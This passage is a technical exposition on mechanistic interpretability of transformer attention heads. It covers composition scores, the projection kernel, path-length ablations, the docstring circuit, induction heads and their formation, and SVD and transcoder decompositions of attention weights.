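Even a correctly computed composition score measures only how strongly an earlier head could affect a later one. For example, an earlier head might move information only to full stops and attend to the start token everywhere else. If the later head never attends to full stops, the two have no V-composition on real text, however well their matrices match. If an earlier head instead adds the same vector at every position, its effect on the later head's keys is the same for every source, so the softmax cancels it. The score also has no sign, so it can't distinguish an earlier head that attracts a later head's attention from one that repels it.

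Another problem is that the score depends on how the weights are scaled. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that it gives most weight to the directions in which the matrices are strongest. A pair that shares one dominant direction can score close to 1, far above the 0.125 of a pair that shares all 64 directions equally. The score also changes if one stretches the coordinates of the residual stream and compensates in the neighbouring matrices, even though the product of the matrices stays the same.

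Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength. It takes the subspace that the earlier head's $W_O$ writes to and the one that the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reads from, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_m .$$

The result is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces in a 768-dimensional stream average about 5.3.

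In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel for K-composition was large for only two pairs of heads, which linked the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and was noisier for the rest. In GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.19, so the measures differ most in how they rank the pairs a researcher would look at first.

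Yamagiwa and colleagues then checked how well each measure ranked heads with known roles in the indirect-object task above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the kernel scored 0.40 and the composition score 0.27. A random order would score roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads had such roles. The kernel's result is encouraging, but the kernel missed some known connections, and they acknowledge that it can't show which tokens are involved. It also ignores strength, so it counts directions that a head barely uses.

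*Talking Heads* (2024) likewise reports that the composition score has been hard to interpret outside toy models. It splits the weight matrices into their singular directions and finds that GPT-2 small and Pythia 160m pass information between layers through a few of these directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) instead uses data, connecting two heads in GPT-2 only where the earlier head directly affects the later head's attention scores on the indirect-object task. The resulting graph may leave out connections that matter on other text.

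### Measuring paths by their length

Virtual heads could matter even if every pair of heads has a low score, since many small effects could add up. Elhage and colleagues checked this by ablation. They couldn't simply set a pair's term to zero, because the model never computes it separately, so they limited the length of the paths instead.

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
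2. Run it again with these patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The loss now reflects the direct path and the single-head terms.
4. Repeat the third step. Each repetition allows paths through one more head.

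The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of the paths that the later run adds. The number of runs grows only with the number of layers, although the number of paths grows exponentially.

For example, a model might have a single number in its stream, an embedding of 1, and two layers with one head each. The first head multiplies its input by 0.5 and the second by 2. In the run with zeros, the stream stays at 1, so we save head outputs of 0.5 and 2. In the next run, we add these saved outputs to the stream, which ends at 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. The second head now receives 1.5, so we save 3 as its new output. The last run ends at 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5, which is the full model's result. The increase of 1 over the previous run comes from the path through both heads, 0.5 × 2.

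In the two-layer model, virtual heads, which are paths through the values of two heads, had a small marginal effect on the loss. Most of the heads' contribution came from single-head terms, mainly those of the second layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore left virtual heads out of their analysis of this model, but said they may matter in others.

The result covers only V-composition, because all the runs use attention patterns from the intact model, which already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. If a previous-token head only helps a second-layer head attend to its target, the procedure attributes that effect to the second-layer head. A first-layer head with a small term may therefore still be necessary to the model.

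### A circuit across four layers

Deeper models have too many paths to examine one by one, so researchers usually choose a narrow task and search for the heads that perform it. In 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak did this for an attention-only model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained on English text and Python code.

The task is to complete docstrings, the descriptions programmers put inside Python functions. Suppose a function's definition lists the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last". The docstring explains them in the same order, each on a line that begins with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the next ":param" should be followed by "files". The model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

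A model could predict the next argument name in a docstring by counting lines or by excluding names it has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to isolate a third method, which finds the last documented name in the function definition and takes the one after it. They added extra arguments to the definition so that the other methods would fail. The model was then right 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

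To trace the information, they replaced activations with ones from a prompt that had different names, and measured how far the right name's logit fell relative to the best wrong one. They write 1.4 for head 4 in layer 1, counting both from zero. The main steps are:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma that follows it.
2. Head 2.0 copies this information from the comma to the position of "files". This is V-composition, since head 2.0 passes on what head 1.4 has brought.
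3. In the docstring, head 1.4 attends from the last "param" to "size", the name that followed the previous "param", and copies it to the last position. It appears to find "size" by K-composition with head 0.2, which attends to preceding tokens.
4. The last position now holds "size" for the queries of heads 3.0 and 3.6 (Q-composition), and the position of "files" holds it for their keys (K-composition). The two heads attend to "files" about twice as strongly as to the other arguments and raise its logit.

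No chain in this circuit has more than three heads, but a similar three-layer attention-only model still couldn't do the task, perhaps because it had too little capacity or training. Three-layer models with MLP layers could do it. The circuit also depends on V-composition, which mattered little in the two-layer model.

Head 1.4 attends to the last few tokens at the comma but works like an induction head at "param". Some other heads have supporting roles that are hard to see from the weights alone. Head 0.5 mostly transforms the embedding of the current token. Forcing it to attend only to that token reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1, whereas removing its information at a single position could reduce it by up to 1.1. A table that connects later heads only to the raw embeddings would leave out this transformation, so it also has to include the path through head 0.5.

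Head 0.4 supplies information about position without using position vectors. It gives every token nearly the same attention score, so the share of attention that goes to the start token shrinks as the text gets longer. Head 1.4 uses that share to attend to the most recent docstring line. Swapping the position vectors of the two documented names barely changed where head 1.4 attended, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at those names reversed which one head 1.4 attended to more.

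Heimersheim and Janiak then tested whether the heads they had found were enough. They kept eight of them (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and replaced the outputs of all others with outputs from other prompts:

| Heads left intact | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The eight heads | 42% |
| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

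The eight heads keep about 64% of the full model's margin over chance. Heimersheim and Janiak described the result more cautiously, as up to half of the model's performance. Accuracy is an awkward measure here because eleven heads score slightly higher than the whole model, and removing two heads raises accuracy a lot. A circuit can match the model's accuracy by leaving out heads that hurt it, without reproducing what the model does on each prompt. The test also left each head intact at every position, so it didn't check the individual connections in the four steps.

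The circuit later became a test case for automated searches. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) described it as 37 connections between inputs, heads and output. Its search found many of the same heads, missed some and added others. The paper also notes that two of the heads chosen by hand don't matter on docstring prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak had expected their replacement tests to miss heads 0.2 and 0.4, because the word "param" appears in the same places in every prompt, so a head output that depends only on that word doesn't change from prompt to prompt.

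*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compared the manual circuit of eight heads with one found by its automated search, using only prompts that the full model got right. On a scale where ablating every head gives 0, the manual circuit scored 0.54, the automatic one 0.57 and an augmented circuit 0.66. The manual circuit did nearly as well as the automatic one, but these scores don't confirm the order of the steps.

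### Later work on three layers

More recent studies have often trained small models on artificial tasks, where the researchers know which information the model must combine. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each text mixed together five chains of the form "A→B, B→C" and ended with the first item of one chain. The model had to predict that chain's last item. The model also had MLP layers, but skipping them barely changed its accuracy, so it solved the task mainly with its attention heads.

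For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to guess among the five end items, which the heads did through V-composition. In the second layer, each item on the right of an arrow collected all the earlier items on the left of an arrow. The third layer's head raised the logits of the right-hand items and, through its values, lowered those of the collected left-hand items. These two contributions cancelled for B, which is on the right of one arrow and the left of another, while C kept its high logit because it is only on the right.

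After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the model used a different method:

1. In the first layer, each right-hand item copies the item on its left, so B's position also contains A, and C's contains B.
2. In the second layer, the final A attends to the position that contains a copied A, and brings B to the last position.
3. In the third layer, the query contains B. The head attends to the position with a copied B and outputs C.

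In the third step, as in the last step of the docstring circuit, earlier heads have prepared both the query and the key, and the final head matches them.

This method needs one layer for each link in the chain, plus one for the initial copying. In theory, a transformer can follow $k$ links with on the order of $\log k$ layers, but the trained model didn't learn to do this. In the task from *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), the next token depends on the token a certain distance back, and the model must infer from the text which of several distances applies. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tried, three-layer models succeeded, and adding more layers brought no improvement.

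## How a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence

If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, "Potter" is a good guess for the next token. A two-layer attention-only model can make such predictions even for two tokens that never appeared together in its training data. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of "Harry" to the position of "Potter". In the second layer, an induction head attends from the new "Harry" to that position and raises the logit of "Potter". The same two heads can do this for a wide range of token pairs.

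A one-layer model has no general way to continue a repeated sequence. Apart from position, its attention score depends only on the destination token and the source token. When the current token is "Harry", an earlier "Potter" therefore gets the same score whether the word before it was "Harry" or "Mrs". *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer model with one head can't solve the general task unless its hidden dimension is exponentially larger than a two-layer model's.

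### The term that finds the match

Let $g$ be the previous-token head and $h$ the induction head. The expansion of $h$'s attention scores has a term with $g$ on the key side (K-composition):

$$\sum_{k \le j} A^g_{jk}\; t_i^T\, W_{\text{match}}\, t_k , \qquad W_{\text{match}} = W_E^T\, W_{QK}^h\, W_{OV}^g\, W_E .$$

Since $g$ attends almost entirely to the previous token, the sum is close to a single entry of $W_{\text{match}}$, in the row for the current token and the column for the token before the source. If $W_{\text{match}}$ has large positive entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, the score is high wherever the token before the source matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues write the term as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^g \otimes W_{\text{match}}$, where the identity means the query uses only the current token and $A^g$ means the keys are shifted by one position.

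This term does not depend on the source token's own identity. That identity matters only for the OV circuit, which has to copy it. The position of "Potter" therefore holds information about both names, and the induction head must use "Harry" in its keys and "Potter" in its values.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replicated the work for a comment published with the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues. In his two-layer attention-only models, the previous-token head's OV matrix copied the earlier token into a new subspace of the residual stream, which kept it separate from the embedding of the token already at that position. The induction head's QK matrix then mapped the copy back to the usual embedding for the comparison.

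### A four-token example

Take a text of four tokens: a start token, "Harry", "Potter" and "Harry". The following numbers are invented.

- The previous-token head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one. The start token can attend only to itself.
- $W_{\text{match}}$ has an entry of 8 for each token with itself and 0 for any two different tokens.
- The induction head also gives the start token a score of 4 from every destination.
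- The induction head's OV table adds 5 to the attended token's own logit. The column for the start token contains only zeros.

From the last "Harry", the induction head has these scores and attention weights:

| Source | What the previous-token head copied there | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | The start token | 4 | 0.04 |
| First "Harry" | Mostly the start token | 0.8 | 0.002 |
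| "Potter" | Mostly "Harry" | 7.2 | 0.96 |
| Last "Harry" | Mostly "Potter" | 0.8 | 0.002 |

"Potter" gets a score of $0.9 \times 8$, or 7.2. Each "Harry" gets 0.8 because the previous-token head puts a tenth of its attention on the current token.

Suppose that only "Potter", "Harry" and "said" can come next, and that the direct path from "Harry" favours "said". If the previous-token head adds nothing to the logits itself, the prediction is as follows:

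| Contribution | "Potter" | "Harry" | "said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "Harry" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction head | 4.79 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.79 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Without the induction head, "Potter" would have a probability of 0.11 and "said" 0.79. If "Potter" comes next, the head reduces the loss from 2.24 to 0.07 nats.

If the last token is instead "said", the start token's score of 4 is the highest, because "said" has not occurred before. The start token gets 93% of the attention, acting as the resting position described earlier, and the head adds less than 0.2 to any logit.

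Matching an earlier token can also make a prediction worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel as a model trained. When induction heads formed, the model became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

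### Evidence from text and weights

Elhage and colleagues chose these heads for their strong K-composition and examined their attention patterns on that same paragraph. The heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token, for example within the names "Dursley" and "Potters", which span several tokens. Multiplying the attended values by the output and unembedding matrices showed that the heads also raised the correct token's logit. This evidence suggested the rule but couldn't establish it. One familiar paragraph is little evidence of how a head behaves in general, and a head could attend to "Potter" from "Harry" just because the two words often go together.

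"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested the model on tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, with the whole random sequence repeated three times. This text is very unlike the training data, and knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, so they must be using the repetition itself. A copying head in a one-layer model could not use the repetition this way, because it attends to tokens that can plausibly follow the current one.

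A head that always attended the same distance back would also pass the test with a repeated block of fixed length. But the repeats in the Harry Potter paragraph come at irregular distances, so the two observations together make a purely positional explanation unlikely. Neither observation shows how the head finds its target.

The weights provide a third piece of evidence. If the proposed mechanism is right, both $W_{\text{match}}$ and the OV circuit should connect each token mainly with itself. In the eigenvalue test for copying, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. In a plot of all heads by these two measures, the induction heads clustered in the corner where both measures were highest.

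The team considered whether this result was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition with the previous-token head, and $W_{\text{match}}$ is built from the same product of matrices. They argued that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in either the matching matrix or the OV circuit. Multiplying $W_{\text{match}}$ by −1, for example, would leave the composition score unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue negative, and the head would then avoid matches. The software error described earlier makes the worry somewhat stronger, because the faulty score favoured heads whose queries use the same subspace as the previous-token head's values. But that score doesn't depend on sign either, so the team's argument still holds.

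Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score correlated well with the trace of $W_{\text{match}}$, and the copying score with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. The behavioural scores do not use composition, so this agreement is less likely to be circular.

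On a simpler task, the weights show the whole algorithm. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer. Each text consisted of pairs of an item and its label, followed by one of the items again, and the model had to give that item's label. With only 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could display every product of weights that affects a score or an output. One block dominated each step:

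1. In the first layer's scores, the large entries connected each position with the one before it.
2. In the second layer's scores, they connected each token with its own copy as written by the first head.
3. In the output, they connected each token retrieved by the second head with its own logit.

The rest was mostly noise from initialisation and training. This is about as direct as weight-level evidence can be, but the task required only induction, while a language model's heads share the residual stream with many other rules.

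### Matching several tokens

Matching one token is often too weak. After "the", an induction head would find dozens of earlier occurrences with different continuations. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the first-layer heads mentioned earlier, which attend further back than the previous token, serve to create a term with earlier heads on both sides:

$$A^{g_1} \otimes A^{g_2} \otimes W ,$$

where $g_1$ attends one token back and $g_2$ two tokens back. On "A B C ... A B", the query at the last B then contains A, and the key at C also contains A, from two tokens back. Together with the ordinary term, which matches B, this favours places where both tokens agree. Scherlis also found that his induction heads matched two-token patterns of this kind.

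Researchers have since used Markov chains to study the problem. These are artificial texts in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Each text has its own probabilities, so a model has to estimate them from the text. An induction head can do this by dividing its attention. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" twice and "said" once, equal attention to those three tokens gives "Potter" a weight of two thirds and "said" a weight of one third. *Selective Induction Heads* describes earlier work in which transformers formed "statistical induction heads" that computed such estimates from pairs of tokens.

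For larger $k$, exact matches become rare. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer model without MLP layers can also use partial matches. The first layer has $k$ heads, which copy the tokens one, two and up to $k$ places back. The single head in the second layer compares the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before each source and adds an amount to the score for every agreement. If this amount is $\beta$ for each place, the predicted probability of token $m$ is

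$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s e^{\beta n_s}} ,$$

where $n_s$ is the number of agreements at source $s$, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\kappa$ is the score of the start token. In this construction the model outputs the probabilities directly, without a final softmax.

For example, let $k = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, and leave out the start token. The text ends in "A B". Earlier, "A B" occurred once, followed by C, and B occurred three times after other tokens, followed each time by D. At 20 other sources, neither token matches. Before normalization, the full match has a weight of $e^4$, or 54.6, each partial match has a weight of 7.4, and each of the other sources has a weight of 1. C therefore gets a probability of 0.56 and D gets 0.23. If "A B" had never occurred before, D would get 0.53, so the head uses the shorter match without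 needing a separate rule. With $\beta = 10$, the full match would get more than 99.9% of the weight, and the head would act as a strict induction head.

The start token has a different role here than in the four-token example. Its value spreads evenly over the vocabulary, which has the same effect as adding a small constant to every token's count. This keeps the model from giving zero probability to a continuation it hasn't seen yet.

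D'Angelo and colleagues then trained models on chains with $k = 2$ and five tokens. In one set of texts, the probabilities after each pair of tokens were unrelated to those after any other pair, and adding a constant to the counts was the best possible method. Models with a start token learned to use it to add this constant, while models without one relied on partial matches. In the other set, pairs that ended in the same token had similar probabilities. Models trained on these texts used partial matches even with a start token, and they predicted better than any method that added a fixed constant. They gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token, which was more informative. A standard two-layer transformer with an MLP layer developed the same attention patterns. However, partial matches are far more common with a five-token vocabulary than in ordinary text, so these experiments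 don't show how much language models depend on them.

### Similar tokens and position vectors

Tokens with similar vectors will partly match one another, because $W_{\text{match}}$ connects about 50,000 tokens through a head with 64 dimensions and so can't be a perfect identity matrix. Scherlis found the same kind of imprecision in the outputs of his induction heads, whose OV circuits also raised the logits of tokens with similar meanings.

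Olsson and colleagues described much looser matching in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters and MLP layers. One head attended from a sentence in one language to the next corresponding word in an earlier translation, even where the word order differed. On random tokens its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, and the team guessed that later layers processed its output further. Another head worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colons, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also copied repeated random sequences, so they met the definition of an induction head. The team could not trace either mechanism through the MLP layers, so it showed what these heads do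 without explaining it from the weights.

Models that add position vectors to the residual stream can find the next token in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2, which has MLP layers:

1. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position vector.
2. The induction head uses this vector in its query (Q-composition).
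3. Its QK matrix rotates the vector forward by one position, so it attends to the token after the previous occurrence.

If "Harry" was at position 5, the query matches position 6. This mechanism uses no previous-token head and would not show up in $W_{\text{match}}$. A head that works this way would pass the test on repeated random tokens just as well, so the test can't identify the circuit behind the behaviour. The models Elhage and colleagues studied can't use this mechanism because they have no position vectors in the residual stream.

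### When induction heads form in training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues traced the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers. The heads appeared abruptly, early in training. The team put this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens overall and about 1 to 3 billion in the small models, which were trained on 10 billion in total. During the same period, the loss curve had a visible bump and in-context learning rose sharply. Measured as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text, it went from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

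The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. As the team noted, models might learn to compose layers in general at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They tested the idea by changing the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current and the previous token's keys:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1} ,$$

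where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. A single layer can then perform induction, because the key at "Potter" already contains "Harry". With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

The strongest evidence is that ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. These models suit this test because their direct path depends only on the current token, so any benefit from earlier text must come through the attention heads. Ordinary copying heads were the only other obvious explanation in a two-layer model, but one-layer models also have them and show little in-context learning.

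These were pattern-preserving ablations, which don't measure how previous-token heads contribute by directing the induction heads. The result therefore identifies the heads that contribute directly to the prediction, but not every head that the prediction needs. For small models with MLP layers, the team considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism. The team had no ablations for its large models, and the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models remained a hypothesis based on correlations and analogy.

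Muşat and colleagues later analysed mathematically how the induction head forms in a simplified version of their item-and-label model. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that training uses the whole data distribution at every step and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these conditions, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, regardless of the model's size. Only three became large in their experiments, one for each step of the algorithm. When they trained these three and held the other 16 at zero, the loss fell by almost the same amount, slightly sooner. They also proved that the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. This result applies to a task where induction is the only thing to learn. In a language model, the timing also depends on how often the training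 text repeats itself.

### The same matching in masked diffusion models

More recent evidence comes from masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and can attend to visible tokens on both sides. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained such models with one to three attention layers and no MLP layers, along with ordinary left-to-right models of the same design. For the weight analysis, they replaced the varying scale in layer normalisation with a constant and briefly retrained the diffusion models, so that the attention scores split exactly into separate terms.

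Every masked position has the same embedding, so an induction head can't get its query from the current token as it does in "A B ... A". The models used the neighbouring tokens instead. In the first layer, one head copied the token to the left and another copied the token to the right, both at the masked position and at its earlier counterpart. Induction heads in the second layer then matched the two positions by comparing these copies, which used Q-composition as well as K-composition.

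Each combination of components adds a term to the attention score from the mask to the correct source. For all selected induction heads in six models, the largest measured term came from the same neighbour head supplying both the query and the key. This term added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Since the softmax exponentiates scores, adding 2.7 multiplies a source's weight relative to the others by about 15, and adding 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

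The results of ablating heads were consistent with the weights. Induction was measured as the gain in log-probability on repeated random tokens compared with unrepeated ones, which was 3.5 to 3.9 nats in the two-layer models when the repeated source came first. Removing the main left-neighbour head lowered this gain by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the main right-neighbour head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. In another test, two sources supported different answers, one matching only the left neighbour and the other only the right. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing either neighbour head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

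The evidence for copying is less complete. In a random sample of 26 tokens, one representative induction head tended to raise the logit of the token it attended to. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it raised the attended token's logit more than any other for only about one token in five, though that is far above chance. Each model had four or five such heads, and the result for one head doesn't show how well they copy together.

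## Splitting attention weights into parts other than heads

A single head can do several jobs, as head 1.4 did in the docstring circuit, and a job can also be split among several heads. Suppose two heads in the same layer read the same direction from each source token, but the first adds it to the residual stream and the second subtracts it. The first puts 0.6 of its attention on the current token and 0.4 on the previous one, and the second puts 0.2 and 0.8. Their sum is 0.4 times the current token's value minus 0.4 times the previous token's, so together they measure how the two tokens differ along that direction. A single head couldn't do this, because attention weights are never negative.

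The architecture fixes the number and size of the heads before training, so they may not match the functions the model learns. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to divide attention weights, mostly in models with MLP layers.

### Anthropic's 2025 update

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described several attempts to split attention weights into parts other than heads. They studied language models with MLP layers, and their main attempts used an 18-layer model. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

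Their most ambitious attempt was a replacement layer with many more heads than the original. They trained it to produce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs, and they wanted each new head to do one job. To encourage this, they looked for a penalty on complicated heads and settled on

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. These are the strengths with which the matrix acts along a set of perpendicular directions.

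An example with $\beta = 0.75$ shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. If four unrelated skip-trigrams each need a norm of 1 in both matrices, one head that holds all four has two norms of 4 and a penalty of $16^{0.75}$, or 8. Four separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total, so splitting the skip-trigrams lowers the penalty. An induction head that matches tokens along four directions and copies along four also has two norms of 4 and a penalty of 8. Splitting its copying over four heads would require the full matching circuit in each, which would raise the total penalty to $4 \times 4^{0.75}$, or about 11.3, so the penalty is lower when the induction head stays whole.

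Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues blamed the training setup, which was hard to scale to many heads, left many choices open, and had no clear measure for comparing outcomes. They think the approach could probably work, but they set it aside for narrower studies.

The most useful of these was the multitoken transcoder, a separate network that imitates one attention layer but reuses its attention patterns. Its prediction of the layer's output is

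$$\hat y_i = \sum_f u_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h a_{fh} A^h_{ij}\Big)\, z_f(x_j) ,$$

where $z_f(x_j)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at the source and $u_f$ is the direction it writes at the destination. The numbers $a_{fh}$ mix the heads' patterns into one pattern per feature. They can be negative, so a feature can represent a difference like the one in the two-head example. With 100,000 features, the team did find features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, though they weren't sure what these were for. Other features performed induction, and these relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads.

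Jermyn and colleagues tested whether jobs are spread over heads by training a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features attended between unrelated tokens. They took this as moderate evidence that heads share jobs. The result shows that mixtures of heads give a shorter description of the layer, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses those mixtures as units.

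They also looked for jobs spread over layers by training sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, separately and together. The joint version needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They regarded this as significant evidence for representations that span layers. But some of the reduction may occur simply because both layers read the same residual stream, so information that stays at a position can appear in both sets of values even if the heads use it for different purposes.

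None of these studies explains why a head attends where it does, because the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model. To explain this, the team tried to write each attention score as a sum of matched pairs, $s_{ij} \approx \sum_m q_m(x_i)\,k_m(x_j)$, in which each query feature interacts with just one key feature. They could not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the approximation, and adding more features didn't help. Some were specific, such as one for surnames and another for syllables beginning with C or K. The team suspected that pairs of single numbers are too simple and began trying pairs of vectors.

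### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) divides the weights inside one head. It writes the OV matrix as

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T} .$$

Each term measures how much of direction $v_k$ the source contains, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_k$. For the QK matrix, the same formula splits the unscaled attention score into $\sum_k \sigma_k (u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j)$. A head with 64 internal dimensions has at most 64 terms in each sum. SVD requires no text data and little computation, but it always produces perpendicular directions, even if the directions the head uses for its different functions are not perpendicular.

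For example, suppose a head copies two directions, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, with equal strength. Its OV matrix is

$$a a^T + b b^T = \begin{bmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and the corresponding singular directions are proportional to $(2, 1)$, the direction of $a + b$, and $(1, -2)$, the direction of $a - b$. So SVD gives a strong job and a weak one, and neither is one of the two equal jobs we started with.

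In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. To find the directions that matter for a task, they multiplied each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1, then adjusted the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while making the sum of the masks small. On the indirect-object task, keeping about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", keeping about 3% gave 75%, compared with 77%.

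They then examined head 9.6, which helps to copy the right name in the indirect-object task. Several directions of its QK matrix had high masks:

- The first gave a very high score to the first token of the text and low scores elsewhere.
- The seventh separated names from actions. Names and similar tokens scored 3.5 on average, while words such as "went" and "gave" scored −4.4.
- The 28th favoured names, often more strongly at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

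Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations, but the evidence is also consistent with a single rule. All these terms add up to one attention score, and a head that attends to names, or to the first token if there are none, could need all of them. The descriptions also come mainly from inspecting which tokens score highly.

### Large singular values that a task does not use

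A singular value gives the size of a direction's output for an input of length 1 along $v_k$. It doesn't depend on how often real text produces such an input, or on whether the input differs between the cases that the model has to tell apart. Two OV directions from the pronoun task show the difference. Both raise the logits of words such as "she" and "her":

| Direction | Singular value | Mean activation, "he" texts | Mean activation, "she" texts | Mask |
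|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in head 11.7 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |
| Strongest in head 10.9 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |

Between the two kinds of text, the output of the first direction changes by $22.07 \times 0.019$, or about 0.4, and the output of the second changes by $9.15 \times 0.925$, or about 8.5. The second direction therefore carries about twenty times as much information about the pronoun, despite its smaller singular value. Across tasks, the learned masks preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the largest singular values did.

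A direction can affect the prediction even if its mask is near zero. For OV directions, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the masked part with its value on a similar text that had a different answer. The direction in head 11.7 has almost the same value on both texts, so masking it changes little, but deleting it would remove a large, steady push towards "she".

They also tested the pronoun directions by swapping their average activations between the two kinds of text and amplifying their singular values. This reversed nearly all the pronouns, but it also moved the average logit difference from about +2.5 to −42. The result shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but such a large change is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at normal strength.

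Training the masks took one GPU and one or two thousand texts per task, but a researcher has to train them again for each new task. Because the method splits each head separately, it can't group parts of different heads that together do one job.

### Learning parts that few inputs need

Learned parameter decomposition drops the requirement that the parts be perpendicular. It writes a weight matrix as

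$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{T} ,$$

where $C$ can be larger than the number of rows or columns. In the example above, $a a^T$ and $b b^T$ would be a valid answer. But so would infinitely many other sums, so the method needs a way to choose. It looks for parts of which only a few are necessary on any one input.

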